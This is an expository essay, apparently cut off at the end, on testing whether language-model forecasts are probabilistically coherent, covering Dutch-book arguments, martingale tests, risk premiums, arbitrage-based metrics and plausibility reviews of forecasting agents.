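Coherence alone does not restrict how answers for different dates relate on questions such as "will inflation exceed 3% in June?" and "will inflation exceed 3% in December?". If the June answers fit some distribution and the December answers fit another, a probability measure that treats the two dates as independent agrees with both. The tester therefore learns nothing more by checking the dates together unless the questions are logically connected.

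Even for a share, the calendar condition applies to prices and not to beliefs. A forecaster may think that a share will move to 80 or 120 by June and return to about 100 by December. This forecast implies that buying at 80 would be profitable on average, but it does not expose the forecaster to a Dutch book.

### Deadlines

Questions about the same event with different deadlines are logically connected, because anything that happens by the end of 2027 has also happened by the end of 2028. The probability therefore cannot fall when the deadline is later. If a model gives 20% for 2027 and 15% for 2028, and contracts paying $1 if the event happens are priced at those forecasts, a trader can buy the later contract for 15 cents, sell the earlier one for 20 cents, and keep at least 5 cents.

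Suppose the model instead gives 20% by 2027, 25% by 2028 and 60% by 2029. The atoms are "by the end of 2027" (20%), "during 2028" (5%), "during 2029" (35%) and "later or never" (40%). If the event has not happened before the year begins, its chance is 5/80, or 6.25%, during 2028 and 35/75, or about 47%, during 2029. Such a jump makes sense for a spacecraft that an agency plans to launch in 2029. For an event with no schedule, the jump would need some explanation, even though the answers satisfy the no-arbitrage conditions.

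Whether the deadline rule applies depends on the question's wording. "Will inflation exceed 3% in any month up to December 2028?" has a deadline, so moving the date to December 2029 cannot lower its probability. "Will inflation exceed 3% in December 2028?" covers only one month, so the same change could raise or lower its probability. The two forecasts can also be checked against each other, because the first event includes the second and must be at least as likely.

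If a total can only grow, like the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, the chance that it has passed a given threshold cannot fall as the date moves later, which is the same rule that applies to deadlines. That chance also cannot rise as the threshold rises, so a tester can check a grid of questions across both dates and thresholds. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) covers only thresholds, with pairs such as bitcoin above $200,000 and above $220,000 at the end of 2026, and reports that most models did very well.

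### Conditional bets

Forecasts for different dates often depend on each other, and a tester can ask a model about this dependence directly. De Finetti defined conditional probabilities using bets that the parties call off if the condition fails. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that unemployment ends the year below 5%, given that the central bank cuts interest rates in March. A conditional ticket then costs 60 cents, which the buyer gets back if there is no cut. If there is a cut, the ticket pays $1 when unemployment ends below 5% and nothing otherwise.

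Coherence requires the probability of both events to equal the probability of the condition multiplied by the conditional probability. If the model gives the cut a 50% chance, it must give "a cut, and unemployment below 5%" a 30% chance. Suppose it says 20%. A trader then makes three trades, with these gains in cents:

| Trade | Cut, unemployment below 5% | Cut, unemployment not below 5% | No cut |
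|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket on both events for 20 | +80 | −20 | −20 |
| Sell a conditional ticket for 60 | −40 | +60 | 0 |
| Sell 0.6 of a ticket on the cut for 30 | −30 | −30 | +30 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

*Latent Coherence* tests whether models' answers obey the law of total probability, which follows from this rule. Some of its questions are artificial and state every probability the model needs. On these, each model's direct answer differed from the answer implied by its conditional probabilities by at most about 1.4 percentage points on average. The differences were larger when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, for instance by judging from a news source's record whether it was careful. The arithmetic of conditional probability is therefore not the main difficulty.

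### Forecasts of one outcome over time

The calendar condition failed for inflation because June's inflation and December's inflation are different quantities. But a forecaster can price the same contract on December's inflation in both March and June. The martingale property applies here, so a forecaster's probability for one fixed outcome should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to give later.

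Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 30% chance of becoming law this year, and a committee votes on it tomorrow. The forecaster will move to 50% if the committee approves the bill and to 20% if the committee rejects it. If *p* is the chance of approval, then 0.5*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.3, so *p* must be one third.

If the forecaster gives approval a 50% chance, a trader can make a sure profit by buying a ticket on the bill for 30 cents and selling 0.3 of a ticket on approval for 15 cents. If the committee approves the bill, the trader sells the first ticket back to the forecaster for 50 cents and pays 30 cents on the second. If the committee rejects the bill, the trader sells the first ticket back for 20 cents and owes nothing. The profit is 5 cents either way. The philosopher David Lewis devised the general form of this argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It shows that anyone who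 plans to respond to evidence by adopting anything other than their present conditional probabilities is open to a Dutch book.

The main objection is that the trader exploits a difference between opinions held at two times, and a change of mind is not a contradiction. David Christensen pointed out in 1991 that a trader could make a sure profit from a husband and wife who disagree about the weather, although neither is irrational. Someone's present and future opinions might differ in the same way, and sometimes they should. A person who expects to take a drug tonight that will make them sure they can fly should not become more confident now that they can. The trader also needs to know in advance how the forecaster will respond, and people rarely publish a rule for this.

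The last difficulty is smaller for a language model. A tester can give one copy of the model news of an approval and another news of a rejection, and observe both responses before the committee votes. The rest of the objection still applies. A company's new model need not agree with its old one, and a model may treat invented news differently from real news. To avoid the dispute, a tester can ask only for today's conditional probabilities, which the ordinary Dutch book argument covers.

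Betting aside, the martingale property is useful because it links the accuracy of early forecasts to that of later ones. *Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that, on average, an early forecast's squared distance from the best forecast possible at the time is at most twice the martingale violation plus twice the corresponding distance for the later forecast. So if a model forecasts well with a year to go, and its ten-year forecasts match the average of the forecasts it will later make, its ten-year forecasts must be good too.

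### How much may a forecast move?

Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, applied option pricing to election forecasts by treating a forecast as the price of an event contract. He argued that when the result is very uncertain, the forecast should stay near 50% and hardly move, and that the published forecasts for the 2016 US presidential election broke arbitrage bounds. FiveThirtyEight, for example, gave Hillary Clinton between a 55% and an 85% chance of winning over the last five months of the campaign.

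Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, replied that probabilities updated by the usual rules are automatically martingales, no matter how the vote share behaves. In his example, a candidate's support follows a random walk and the winning threshold equals its projected final mean. Halfway to the election, the forecast is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, whether the polls are volatile or calm. More volatile polls make any given lead less decisive, but they also produce larger leads, and the two effects cancel. Clayton's argument seems right, and it means that large swings in one forecast do not show incoherence.

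Average movement is still limited. Under the martingale property, successive changes are uncorrelated, so the expected sum of their squares up to the outcome equals the starting probability times one minus itself. For a forecast that starts at 30%, this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The expected sum over only part of the period can't be higher. A forecaster whose squared changes on average exceed this limit across many questions is overreacting, and a tester can detect this before any of the questions resolve.

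A fair test must also predict revisions using only what the forecaster knew. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares prices on Kalshi with an official US temperature forecast that updates every hour. When the two disagree, the official forecast tends to move towards the market's earlier figure. Someone watching the market can therefore partly predict the revisions. This suggests that the official forecast could be better, but it does not make the forecast incoherent, because market prices are not among its inputs.

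### Martingale tests on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) reported in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that models violate the martingale property on artificial tasks such as predicting coin flips. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same property on ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They told two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to answer the same question many times in a row, with the earlier answers in view, and read the probability of each option from the model's next-word probabilities. A model's own guesses add no information about the question, so its average probabilities should stay where they started. In the detailed example, which used Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

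The strange instruction may cause part of the drift. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% under the repeated-answer procedure. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently brought accuracy back to 78% and reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues also point out that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for a martingale.

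*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's confidence changes predictably as it reasons. A second model estimated how confident the first sounded at each stage, and the paper measured whether confidence rose more on questions where it was already high. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it did in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. For forecasting questions, the slope of the change in confidence against prior confidence averaged 0.037, so two forecasts that start 50 points apart move about 2 points further apart with each step. Random errors in the first estimate would push this slope below zero, which makes the positive results more convincing. But the effect did not appear in forecasting debates between two copies of a model, where 12 of 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. The models tested, such as GPT-4o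 and DeepSeek R1, are also well behind current ones.

Neither experiment gave the models outside news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) did, using 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, and compared the models' revisions with those of human forecasters on Metaculus. The models often moved in the right direction but by far too little. They were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the shortfall may also reflect missing information, because each model saw only a headline while the human forecasters could read everything published in the meantime. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) used a stricter standard, the change that Bayes' rule requires, and also found that every model moved too little. Larger models came closer, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm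 of model size.

Two forecasts can agree today, and pass every check on today's answers, even if one of them would respond far too strongly to new evidence. The right response depends on how much evidence the forecast already rests on. One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads next time, but for a Bayesian who starts with no preference, another head raises the first forecast to 60% and the second only to about 51%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters make this distinction. They gave each model 64 tosses, either written out or summarized as counts, and measured how strongly new tosses moved its estimate. The models responded as if the written-out record contained 20 to 53 tosses and the summary 9 to 151. The largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest.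 When the models first wrote down the counts as part of their reasoning, the figure was 58 to 67 in either form.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' beliefs about their opponents followed Bayes' rule less closely as the games went on. In early rounds, the beliefs that researchers read from the models' internal activity followed it more closely than the beliefs the models stated.

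Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. A Bayesian's forecast should not depend on the order of examples when the order carries no information, but language models' forecasts do. Chlon and colleagues argue that the practical question is how much this reduces predictive accuracy. On simple prediction tasks, the models' probabilities were closer to a Bayesian's than to the raw frequencies in the data.

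### Risk premiums

The tests so far compare a forecaster's answers with each other. Comparing those answers with option prices can mislead, because the prices include payment for bearing risk. Suppose everyone agrees that the stock market has a 10% chance of crashing this year. Investors are poorer after a crash, so a dollar is worth more to them then. Suppose it is worth 1.6 times as much as a dollar otherwise. A contract that pays $1 after a crash then costs (0.1 × 1.6) / (0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9), or about 15 cents. The probabilities that match market prices in this way form the risk-neutral distribution, in which a crash has a probability of about 15% even though everyone believes the chance is 10%.

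A model that forecasts a 10% chance of a crash can be coherent, and so can a market that prices a $1 crash contract at 15 cents. A trader could buy the contract at the model's price of 10 cents and sell it in the market for 15, keeping 5 cents for certain. This is not a Dutch book against either side, because the model loses only if there is a crash and the market's buyers lose only if there isn't. Testing whether one probability measure fits all of the model's answers is different from testing whether one measure fits both the model and the market. A tester who pooled the model's forecasts with market prices would find "incoherence" in almost every case where the two disagree.

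Taleb defends using risk-neutral probabilities for elections because a premium for one candidate would imply a negative premium for the other, which he finds hard to justify. But people routinely accept negative premiums when they buy insurance. Investors who expect one candidate to damage their businesses may pay more than the expected value for a contract that pays if that candidate wins. Clayton makes the more basic point that a forecaster's task is to assign a probability, not to set a price. The risk-neutral and forecast distributions can disagree about how likely events are, but they must agree about which events are possible, or a trader who believes the forecasts would see an arbitrage in the market.

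Risk premiums also affect tests over time. If the crash contract costs 15 cents and crashes happen 10% of the time, its price must fall by 5 cents on average before the year ends. The prices would fail the martingale test if they were read as beliefs, even though they allow no arbitrage. Share prices tend to drift upward, because investors expect a reward for holding shares. If a share's one-year forward price is 100, a forecaster can expect its price in a year to average 106. A tester who required that average to equal the forward price would wrongly mark the forecast as incoherent.

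## How much to test: selected rules, every logical implication, or plausibility

Twenty related forecasts allow hundreds of comparisons, and a tester has to decide which to make. Paleka and colleagues compare a few answers at a time, using a fixed list of rules. Andrews and Sarkar look for the largest guaranteed profit from betting on all the answers together. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, an article by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, argues that logical checks are too crude for good models, whose most interesting inconsistencies don't break any law of probability.

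### Rules for a few answers at a time

Each of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues chose involves between two and four forecasts:

| Rule | Condition on the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B are the same event in different words |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
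| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) |
| Double conditional | P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

The earlier conditions on thresholds and deadlines are cases of the consequence rule.

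These rules are general enough to fit almost any subject, and a language model can write the questions. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to combine existing forecasting questions into groups. One group asks whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then, and whether both will happen. To avoid combining unrelated questions, such as one about SpaceX's valuation and one about Sri Lanka's rice harvest, the researchers had a model score 2,000 candidates for relevance and kept the best 200 for each rule. When the answers in a group break a rule, the tester also knows roughly where the error is, because each group has only a few answers.

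The method depends on the questions having the relationship that the rule assumes. A second model checks this, but it is easy to get wrong. One example question from Paleka and colleagues is titled as a forecast of whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but under its detailed criteria a landing up to 31 December 2030 counts. If a paraphrase kept only the title's date, a careful forecaster could give the two versions different probabilities and fail the test without being inconsistent.

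### A guaranteed improvement in score

Paleka and colleagues measure how badly a group of answers fails by imagining a trader who bets against the forecaster. If the forecaster's prices never changed, the trader could repeat a winning set of bets forever and make an unlimited profit, so in their version buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down. If the event occurs, a trader who moved its price gains the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. If it does not occur, the trader gains the same difference calculated from the new and old probabilities that it would not occur.

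This gain is also a change in logarithmic score. A forecast's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and higher is better. The arbitrage metric is therefore the largest improvement in total score that someone could guarantee, whatever happens, by replacing the forecaster's answers.

Suppose a model gives 70% to a question and 40% to the same question in different words. The trader does best by moving both to 55.5%:

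| Change | Gain if the event occurs | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First answer from 70% to 55.5% | −0.2321 | +0.3943 |
| Second answer from 40% to 55.5% | +0.3275 | −0.2989 |
| Total | +0.0954 | +0.0954 |

The forecaster would have scored about 0.095 higher by answering 55.5% both times, and we can know this before the event is decided. Giving any one answer between 52.9% and 57.6% both times would have guaranteed some improvement.

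A forecaster whose answers vary a little from run to run will almost never satisfy an equation exactly. Paleka and colleagues therefore count a group as failing only if the metric reaches 0.01. The metric is about that high when a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, but only about 0.0001 when it gives 50% and 51%. They also use a statistical test based on an imaginary forecaster who runs a good simulation of the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. A group fails if its inconsistency is too large for that forecaster's sampling error to explain. Forecasts of 50% and 59% just pass this test.

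The logarithm makes the metric stricter near 0% and 100%. If a model gives 89% to an event and 1% to its opposite, the total is off by 10 points, the same as with 50% and 60%, but the metric is 0.057 for the first pair and 0.010 for the second. This seems reasonable for rare events. An answer of 89% implies an 11% chance of the opposite, eleven times the stated 1%, and that difference would matter to anyone buying insurance.

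### One linear program for all the answers

Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and limit the trader's total stake instead. They begin by listing the atoms and recording which atoms belong to which events. For thresholds of 90, 100 and 110, the record looks like this, with a 1 wherever the event occurs:

| Event | 90 or below | 90 to 100 | 100 to 110 | Above 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
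| Above 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is the incidence matrix *M*. Its entry *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if atom *j* belongs to event *i*, and 0 otherwise. Let *pᵢ* be the model's probability for event *i*, and *bᵢ* the trader's stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against the event. If atom *j* turns out to be the true outcome, the bet on event *i* gains *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*). The trader chooses the stakes to solve

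maximize over *b*: the smallest value, over all atoms *j*, of Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*)

subject to Σᵢ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1.

The result is the arbitrage profit, which is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent. Because the gains are proportional to the stakes, finding it is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. For the earlier answers of 70%, 45% and 50%, the solution is the same trade as before, half the stake on "above 100" and half against "above 110", with the same profit of 0.025.

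The same number has a second meaning. Suppose someone wants to make the forecasts coherent while keeping the largest change to any single answer as small as possible. Here they would move both 45% and 50% to 47.5%, a change of 2.5 points each. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this smallest possible largest change always equals the arbitrage profit. In symbols, it is

the minimum over π of the largest |(*M*π)ᵢ − *pᵢ*|,

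where π assigns a probability to each atom, so *M*π lists the probabilities that π gives to the events.

If a coherent set of probabilities lies within 2.5 points of every answer, then under those probabilities no bet at the stated prices gains more than 0.025 per unit of stake on average. A guaranteed gain cannot exceed the average gain, so the arbitrage profit is at most 0.025. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to prove that some set of bets reaches this limit.

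The right probabilities, whatever they are, must be coherent, so the arbitrage profit implies that at least one of the model's three answers is wrong by 2.5 points or more.

The two measures can rank forecasters differently. Arbitrage profit is 0.05 for answers of 50% and 60% and also for answers of 89% and 1%, because moving both answers by 5 points restores coherence in each pair. Arbitrage profit also depends on the worst inconsistency in a set rather than the total. If a model's forecasts for two shares have no questions in common, the profit for both together equals the larger of the two separate profits. A model that contradicts itself once can therefore score the same as one that does so twenty times on unrelated subjects. Paleka and colleagues' metric adds up across groups, so it would give these two models different scores.

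The program can also handle conditional forecasts, since the gain from a called-off bet is proportional to the stake. But the sure profit no longer equals the largest change to an answer. If the condition is unlikely, the trader will probably get the stake back, so even a large error in the conditional probability yields little profit.

### What pairwise checks miss

Suppose a model gives each of three ministers a 40% chance of resigning this year, and gives each pair a 0% chance of both resigning. These forecasts pass every rule about two events, because for any two ministers there could be a 40% chance that only the first resigns, a 40% chance that only the second does, and a 20% chance that neither does. But the forecasts for all three ministers are inconsistent. If no two ministers can both resign, the three chances cannot total more than 100%, and here they total 120%.

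A trader can profit by selling a ticket on each minister and buying a ticket on each pair, with a sixth of the total stake on each of the six bets. The three sales bring in 3 × 0.4/6 = 0.2, and the tickets on pairs are free. The table gives the results in thirtieths of the total stake:

| Ministers who resign | Received from sales | Owed on single ministers | Won on pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
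| None | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| One | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 6 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Three | 6 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

The trader is guaranteed a profit of at least 1/30. By the duality result, changing every answer by 1/30 is enough to make the forecasts coherent. Each minister's chance falls to about 36.7%, and each pair's rises to about 3.3%.

Checking forecasts two at a time can miss much larger errors in larger groups. A forecaster could give each of ten ministers a 50% chance of resigning and any two of them a 0% chance of both resigning. The forecasts for any two ministers would be consistent, but the ten chances would add up to 500%, when the total can't exceed 100% if at most one minister resigns.

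The laws of probability are mostly rules about two events, and they guarantee coherence only when the forecaster has answered every question that the atoms allow. Three ministers give eight atoms and 256 possible events. If the tester had also asked for the chance that at least one of the first two ministers resigns, a consistent answer would be 80%. Adding the third minister's 40% would give 120% for "at least one of the three", which is impossible, so the "but" rule would have caught the error. The linear program finds the error without the extra questions, but it needs more computation than the selected rules.

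Thresholds for one date avoid this problem because the events are nested, so comparing neighbouring answers is enough to check whether they are all coherent. But these comparisons can understate how large a failure is. If a model gives probabilities of 50%, 52% and 54% for "above 100", "above 110" and "above 120", each neighbouring pair offers an arbitrage profit of 0.01, but betting on "above 100" and against "above 120" gives 0.02.

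### The cost of joint questions

Andrews notes that the time to solve the program grows only polynomially with the number of events and atoms. However, the number of atoms can grow exponentially with the number of questions. Twenty thresholds for one date create 21 atoms, but twenty logically unrelated yes-or-no questions create 2²⁰, more than a million, and forty create more than a trillion. Andrews and Sarkar sort each day's share return into four ranges, so one day has four atoms and a sequence of four days has 256.

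A tester can examine unconnected questions separately and take the larger profit, so these questions alone don't make testing harder. With joint questions, such as whether two shares both fall tomorrow, the tester has to consider the shares' outcomes together.

No known method can quickly check every large set of forecasts on joint questions for coherence. Suppose a forecaster assigns 100% to every statement in a long list, such as "the first minister resigns, or the fourth stays, or the ninth resigns". The forecasts are coherent exactly when some outcome makes all the statements true. Deciding whether such an outcome exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would prove that P = NP.

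Such worst cases need not stop anyone from testing ordinary forecasts. If answers to *n* questions are coherent, they can be reproduced by a distribution that gives positive probability to at most *n* + 1 atoms. A solver can therefore start with a few atoms and add others only when they would bring the distribution closer to the answers. If this still takes too long, a tester can report the best sure profit found so far. That profit is valid even if the search stops early, but failing to find one would not prove that the forecasts are coherent.

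Options on several shares present the same difficulty. A basket option pays the amount by which the combined value of several shares exceeds a strike. According to *Static Arbitrage Bounds on Basket Option Prices*, Bertsimas and Popescu completely solved the problem of finding arbitrage bounds for one asset and showed that it is NP-hard for several assets. The number of linear programs their approximate method needs may grow exponentially with the number of assets.

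Some joint questions are still easy. Suppose a basket option pays the amount by which two shares' combined price exceeds 200. It never pays more than two calls with strike 100, one on each share, pay together, because the shares' separate excesses over 100 add up to at least the combined excess over 200. If those calls cost 9 and 7, the basket option can cost at most 16. This resembles the rule that the probability of "A or B" cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of A and B. *Closed-form solutions to static-arbitrage upper bounds on basket options* gives a formula for the tightest upper bound when the known prices are those of ordinary calls on the individual shares.

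Even a complete test covers only the questions asked. Two shares with four ranges each give 16 joint outcomes, which combine into 65,534 events that are neither impossible nor certain. Andrews and Sarkar asked about 44 of these events, 14 for each share and the 16 joint outcomes. A model that passes has given 44 coherent answers, but its answer to another question could still contradict them. Adding questions can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so scores from different sets of questions are not comparable.

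A tester can deliberately look for revealing questions. Andrews suggests that a second model could propose new problems based on the first model's earlier failures, and Paleka and colleagues suggest something similar for their rules. This would be a good way to find faults but a poor way to compare forecasters, unless all of them then answered the same questions.

### Bounds on questions nobody asked

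Coherent answers also limit what a forecaster can say next without becoming incoherent. Suppose the tester in the ministers example had not asked whether the first and third ministers would both resign. The remaining answers are coherent. They give each minister a 40% chance of resigning and rule out the second resigning along with either of the others. The second minister's resignation takes up 40% of the probability, so the other two 40% chances must fit into the remaining 60%, which means they overlap by at least 20%. They can't overlap by more than 40%, because neither minister's chance of resigning is higher than that. Any answer from 20% to 40% is therefore coherent, and the 0% in the original example is too low.

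De Finetti proved that this always happens. Mundici's *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (2021) gives the finite form of the theorem, which says that if a forecast set is coherent, the possible probabilities of any further event form a closed interval. In the finite case, a probability measure can be written as a list of atom probabilities, and each existing answer imposes a linear equation on that list. The lists that satisfy all the equations form a connected region, and the new event's probability varies smoothly across it, taking every value between its minimum and maximum. If the existing answers are incoherent, no list satisfies all the equations and the interval is empty.

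The mathematician George Boole posed this problem in 1854, asking how the probabilities of some events determine the probability of another. A computer can now find each end of the interval with a linear program, though these programs also become large when many joint questions increase the number of atoms. *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, by Lad, Dickey and Rahman, extends the method to forecasters who give only a range, or say only that one event is more likely than another. This could suit a language model that answers "between 20% and 30%", because the tester would not have to make it choose a single number.

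The narrower the interval, the more a new question can test. An answer that must lie between 20% and 40% can easily fail. For a question with no logical connection to the others, the interval runs from 0% to 100% and every answer passes.

### Forecasts that are coherent but strange

FutureSearch gives an example in which the interval is narrow but still allows an answer that looks absurd. An agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These answers are coherent, because the extension theorem allows anything from 0% to 8% for Austria given the 8%. But they imply an 87.5% chance that Austria is among the targets if Russia invades any European country other than Ukraine. FutureSearch would raise the 8% a little and cut the 7% a lot.

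FutureSearch argues that the logical checks mainly catch very bad forecasters, because leading agents rarely fail them outright. Its own agents spend several minutes researching each question and read dozens of pages. Andrews and Sarkar tested models that did no such research, and found forecasts that would allow a sure profit. But a small error in adding up the probabilities of share returns may well matter less to users than a forecast that Austria is Russia's most likely target.

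To find such problems, FutureSearch has a language model review an agent's forecasts in date order. The model groups related questions by theme, writes a "house view" on each theme, and revises forecasts that do not fit. FutureSearch measures inconsistency as the average number of percentage points by which the review moves each forecast. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* traces the idea to Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, who in 1966 drew up grids of how each future event would change the probability of the others. Experts had to fill in these grids by hand. A language model can now review a whole benchmark for a few dollars, compared with a few thousand for the original research. But most questions in the benchmark have no related questions, so the review does not change them.

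FutureSearch also argues that this broader kind of coherence is hard to fake. If each forecast is defensible on its own, a set can be consistent but wrong only if all the errors point in a coordinated direction, and FutureSearch argues that producing such a set takes effort. It also reports that agents with more consistent forecasts were more accurate. The argument about effort seems too strong, though, because a single mistaken assumption can produce coordinated errors. A forecaster who wrongly expects a recession will be too pessimistic about employment, tax revenue and company profits, and a review for consistency would not catch these errors.

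Option prices can also be free of arbitrage and still make no sense, like the price of 8.9 for the call at 110. The range of arbitrage-free prices can be especially wide for options on several shares. In *Static versus dynamic arbitrage bounds on multivariate option prices*, D'Aspremont compares the basket option prices that a standard model allows with those that rule out only buy-and-hold arbitrage. He finds many prices that the model cannot reproduce but that do not necessarily offer buy-and-hold arbitrage.

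In 2000, John Cochrane and Jesús Saá-Requejo proposed narrower limits called good-deal bounds. These exclude prices that would let an investor earn an implausibly high average profit for the risk, even if the profit is not certain. A common measure of profit relative to risk is the Sharpe ratio, the average profit divided by its standard deviation.

In the Austria example, the narrower bounds require the tester to supply a probability and a limit on the Sharpe ratio, neither of which can be derived from the agent's forecasts. Suppose the tester thinks the true chance of an invasion is 0.5%. Someone who sells a ticket that pays $1 if there is an invasion, at the agent's price of 7 cents, then gains 6.5 cents on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 cents, for a Sharpe ratio of about 0.92. If the tester rules out ratios above 0.5, the ticket can cost at most about 4 cents, and the agent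 fails. But if the tester thinks the true chance is 2%, the same limit allows a price of up to 9 cents, and the agent passes.

### Whose beliefs does a plausibility check test?

Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that anyone lands people on Mars by some date, and a 7% chance that SpaceX does. The numbers and the logical relationship are the same as in the Austrian example, but few people would object, because SpaceX could easily be the only organisation likely to succeed in time. The Austrian forecast looks absurd because of what we know about Russia and Austria, and the checker has to supply that knowledge.

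De Finetti would have objected to calling such a forecast inconsistent. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, describes de Finetti's view that probabilities are subjective, coherent degrees of expectation. On this view, a checker who finds 7% too high for Austria only disagrees with the forecaster.

When a language model revises forecasts to fit its own house view, an agent whose forecasts already fit that view will need fewer changes, so the score partly measures agreement with the reviewer. The reviewer can also make mistakes. In eight of the revisions that FutureSearch examined, the reviewing model reached one number in its reasoning but recorded another, nearly always only the first digit of the intended number. FutureSearch corrected these, but an error in the reasoning itself would be harder to spot.

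The problem is worst when the forecaster knows more than the checker, the situation that first led researchers to test AI systems for consistency. If an agent had found good evidence of a specific threat to Austria, a less informed reviewer might mistake its best forecast for an error and change it. A logical check avoids this problem because two probabilities that together violate the laws of probability cannot both be right, however much the forecaster knows.

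A tester can often turn a doubt about plausibility into a logical check by asking another question. In the Austrian case, the tester could ask how likely Austria is to be among the targets if Russia invades another European country. Suppose the agent says 10%. Combined with its 8% for any invasion, this implies 0.8% for Austria, but the agent gave 7%. A trader could sell a ticket on Austria for 7 cents, buy a conditional ticket for 10 cents, and buy a tenth of a ticket on any invasion for 0.8 cents. The trader would gain 6.2 cents in every case. The tester used knowledge of geography to choose the question, but the contradiction is between the agent's own answers.

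Questions about other countries can have the same effect. If the agent gives 3% to Russia invading Estonia but not Austria, this and the 7% for Austria add up to 10%, more than the 8% for an invasion of any further European country. The extra questions make the test longer but less dependent on the checker's opinions. If the agent instead confirms that Austria would be among the targets in 87.5% of the cases where Russia invades a further European country, and all its other answers agree, the forecasts are consistent. The checker may still be right to reject them, but needs evidence about Russia to do so.

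## The objection that a model's answers do not come from one probability measure

A coherence test checks whether all of a forecaster's answers could come from one probability measure. One objection is that nobody should expect this of a language model. A person who forecasts rain presumably has an opinion about the weather and reports it whenever someone asks. A language model is a function that turns text into probabilities for the next word. It computes its answers to "will it rain tomorrow?" and "will it stay dry tomorrow?" separately, and nothing in the calculation makes them add up to 100%.

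Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace this to training. Developers train a model to reproduce the text that follows a passage, or they score its responses to prompts one at a time. In both cases, the training objective is a sum over separate examples, with no term that compares answers to related prompts. Consistency can still emerge, because a model that gave the best possible forecast on every question would also give consistent answers. But Pres and colleagues argue that this mainly happens when the data follow regular patterns, the model is flexible enough, and the training examples cover enough cases. Questions about 2036 don't yet have known outcomes to use as training examples.

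### Beliefs and reports

If the objection is right, a failed test may reveal little about what a model believes. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that one has to define a model's degrees of belief before asking whether they are coherent. A model's built-in probabilities are for the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and don't measure how strongly it believes something. After the words "The director of *Fight Club* was", a model might give "David" 60% and "the" 20%, but 60% need not be its degree of belief that the director's name was David.

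In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible that models have degrees of belief but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if models have them, the usual methods of measuring them may not work. For example, a model could state sensible probabilities by imitating a careful forecaster.

Matta and colleagues account for this gap in their definitions. Their confidence function gives the model's degree of belief in each possible answer. It is an ideal, derived from a single probability measure and independent of how someone phrases the question. An estimator is any procedure for approximating it. They test whether an estimator's figures could have come from such a function, without assuming that real models have one.

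Estimating a model's confidence by repeating a question requires a further assumption, called sampling faithfulness, that the model gives each answer with a frequency equal to the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. It is not obvious why a model would do this. A person who is 70% sure that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* will name him every time, not seven times in ten.

The frequencies also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. Matta and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5. For one-word answers, this squares the probabilities the model would have at a temperature of 1, then rescales them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%, and at most one of these pairs can match the model's beliefs.

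### A test on factual questions

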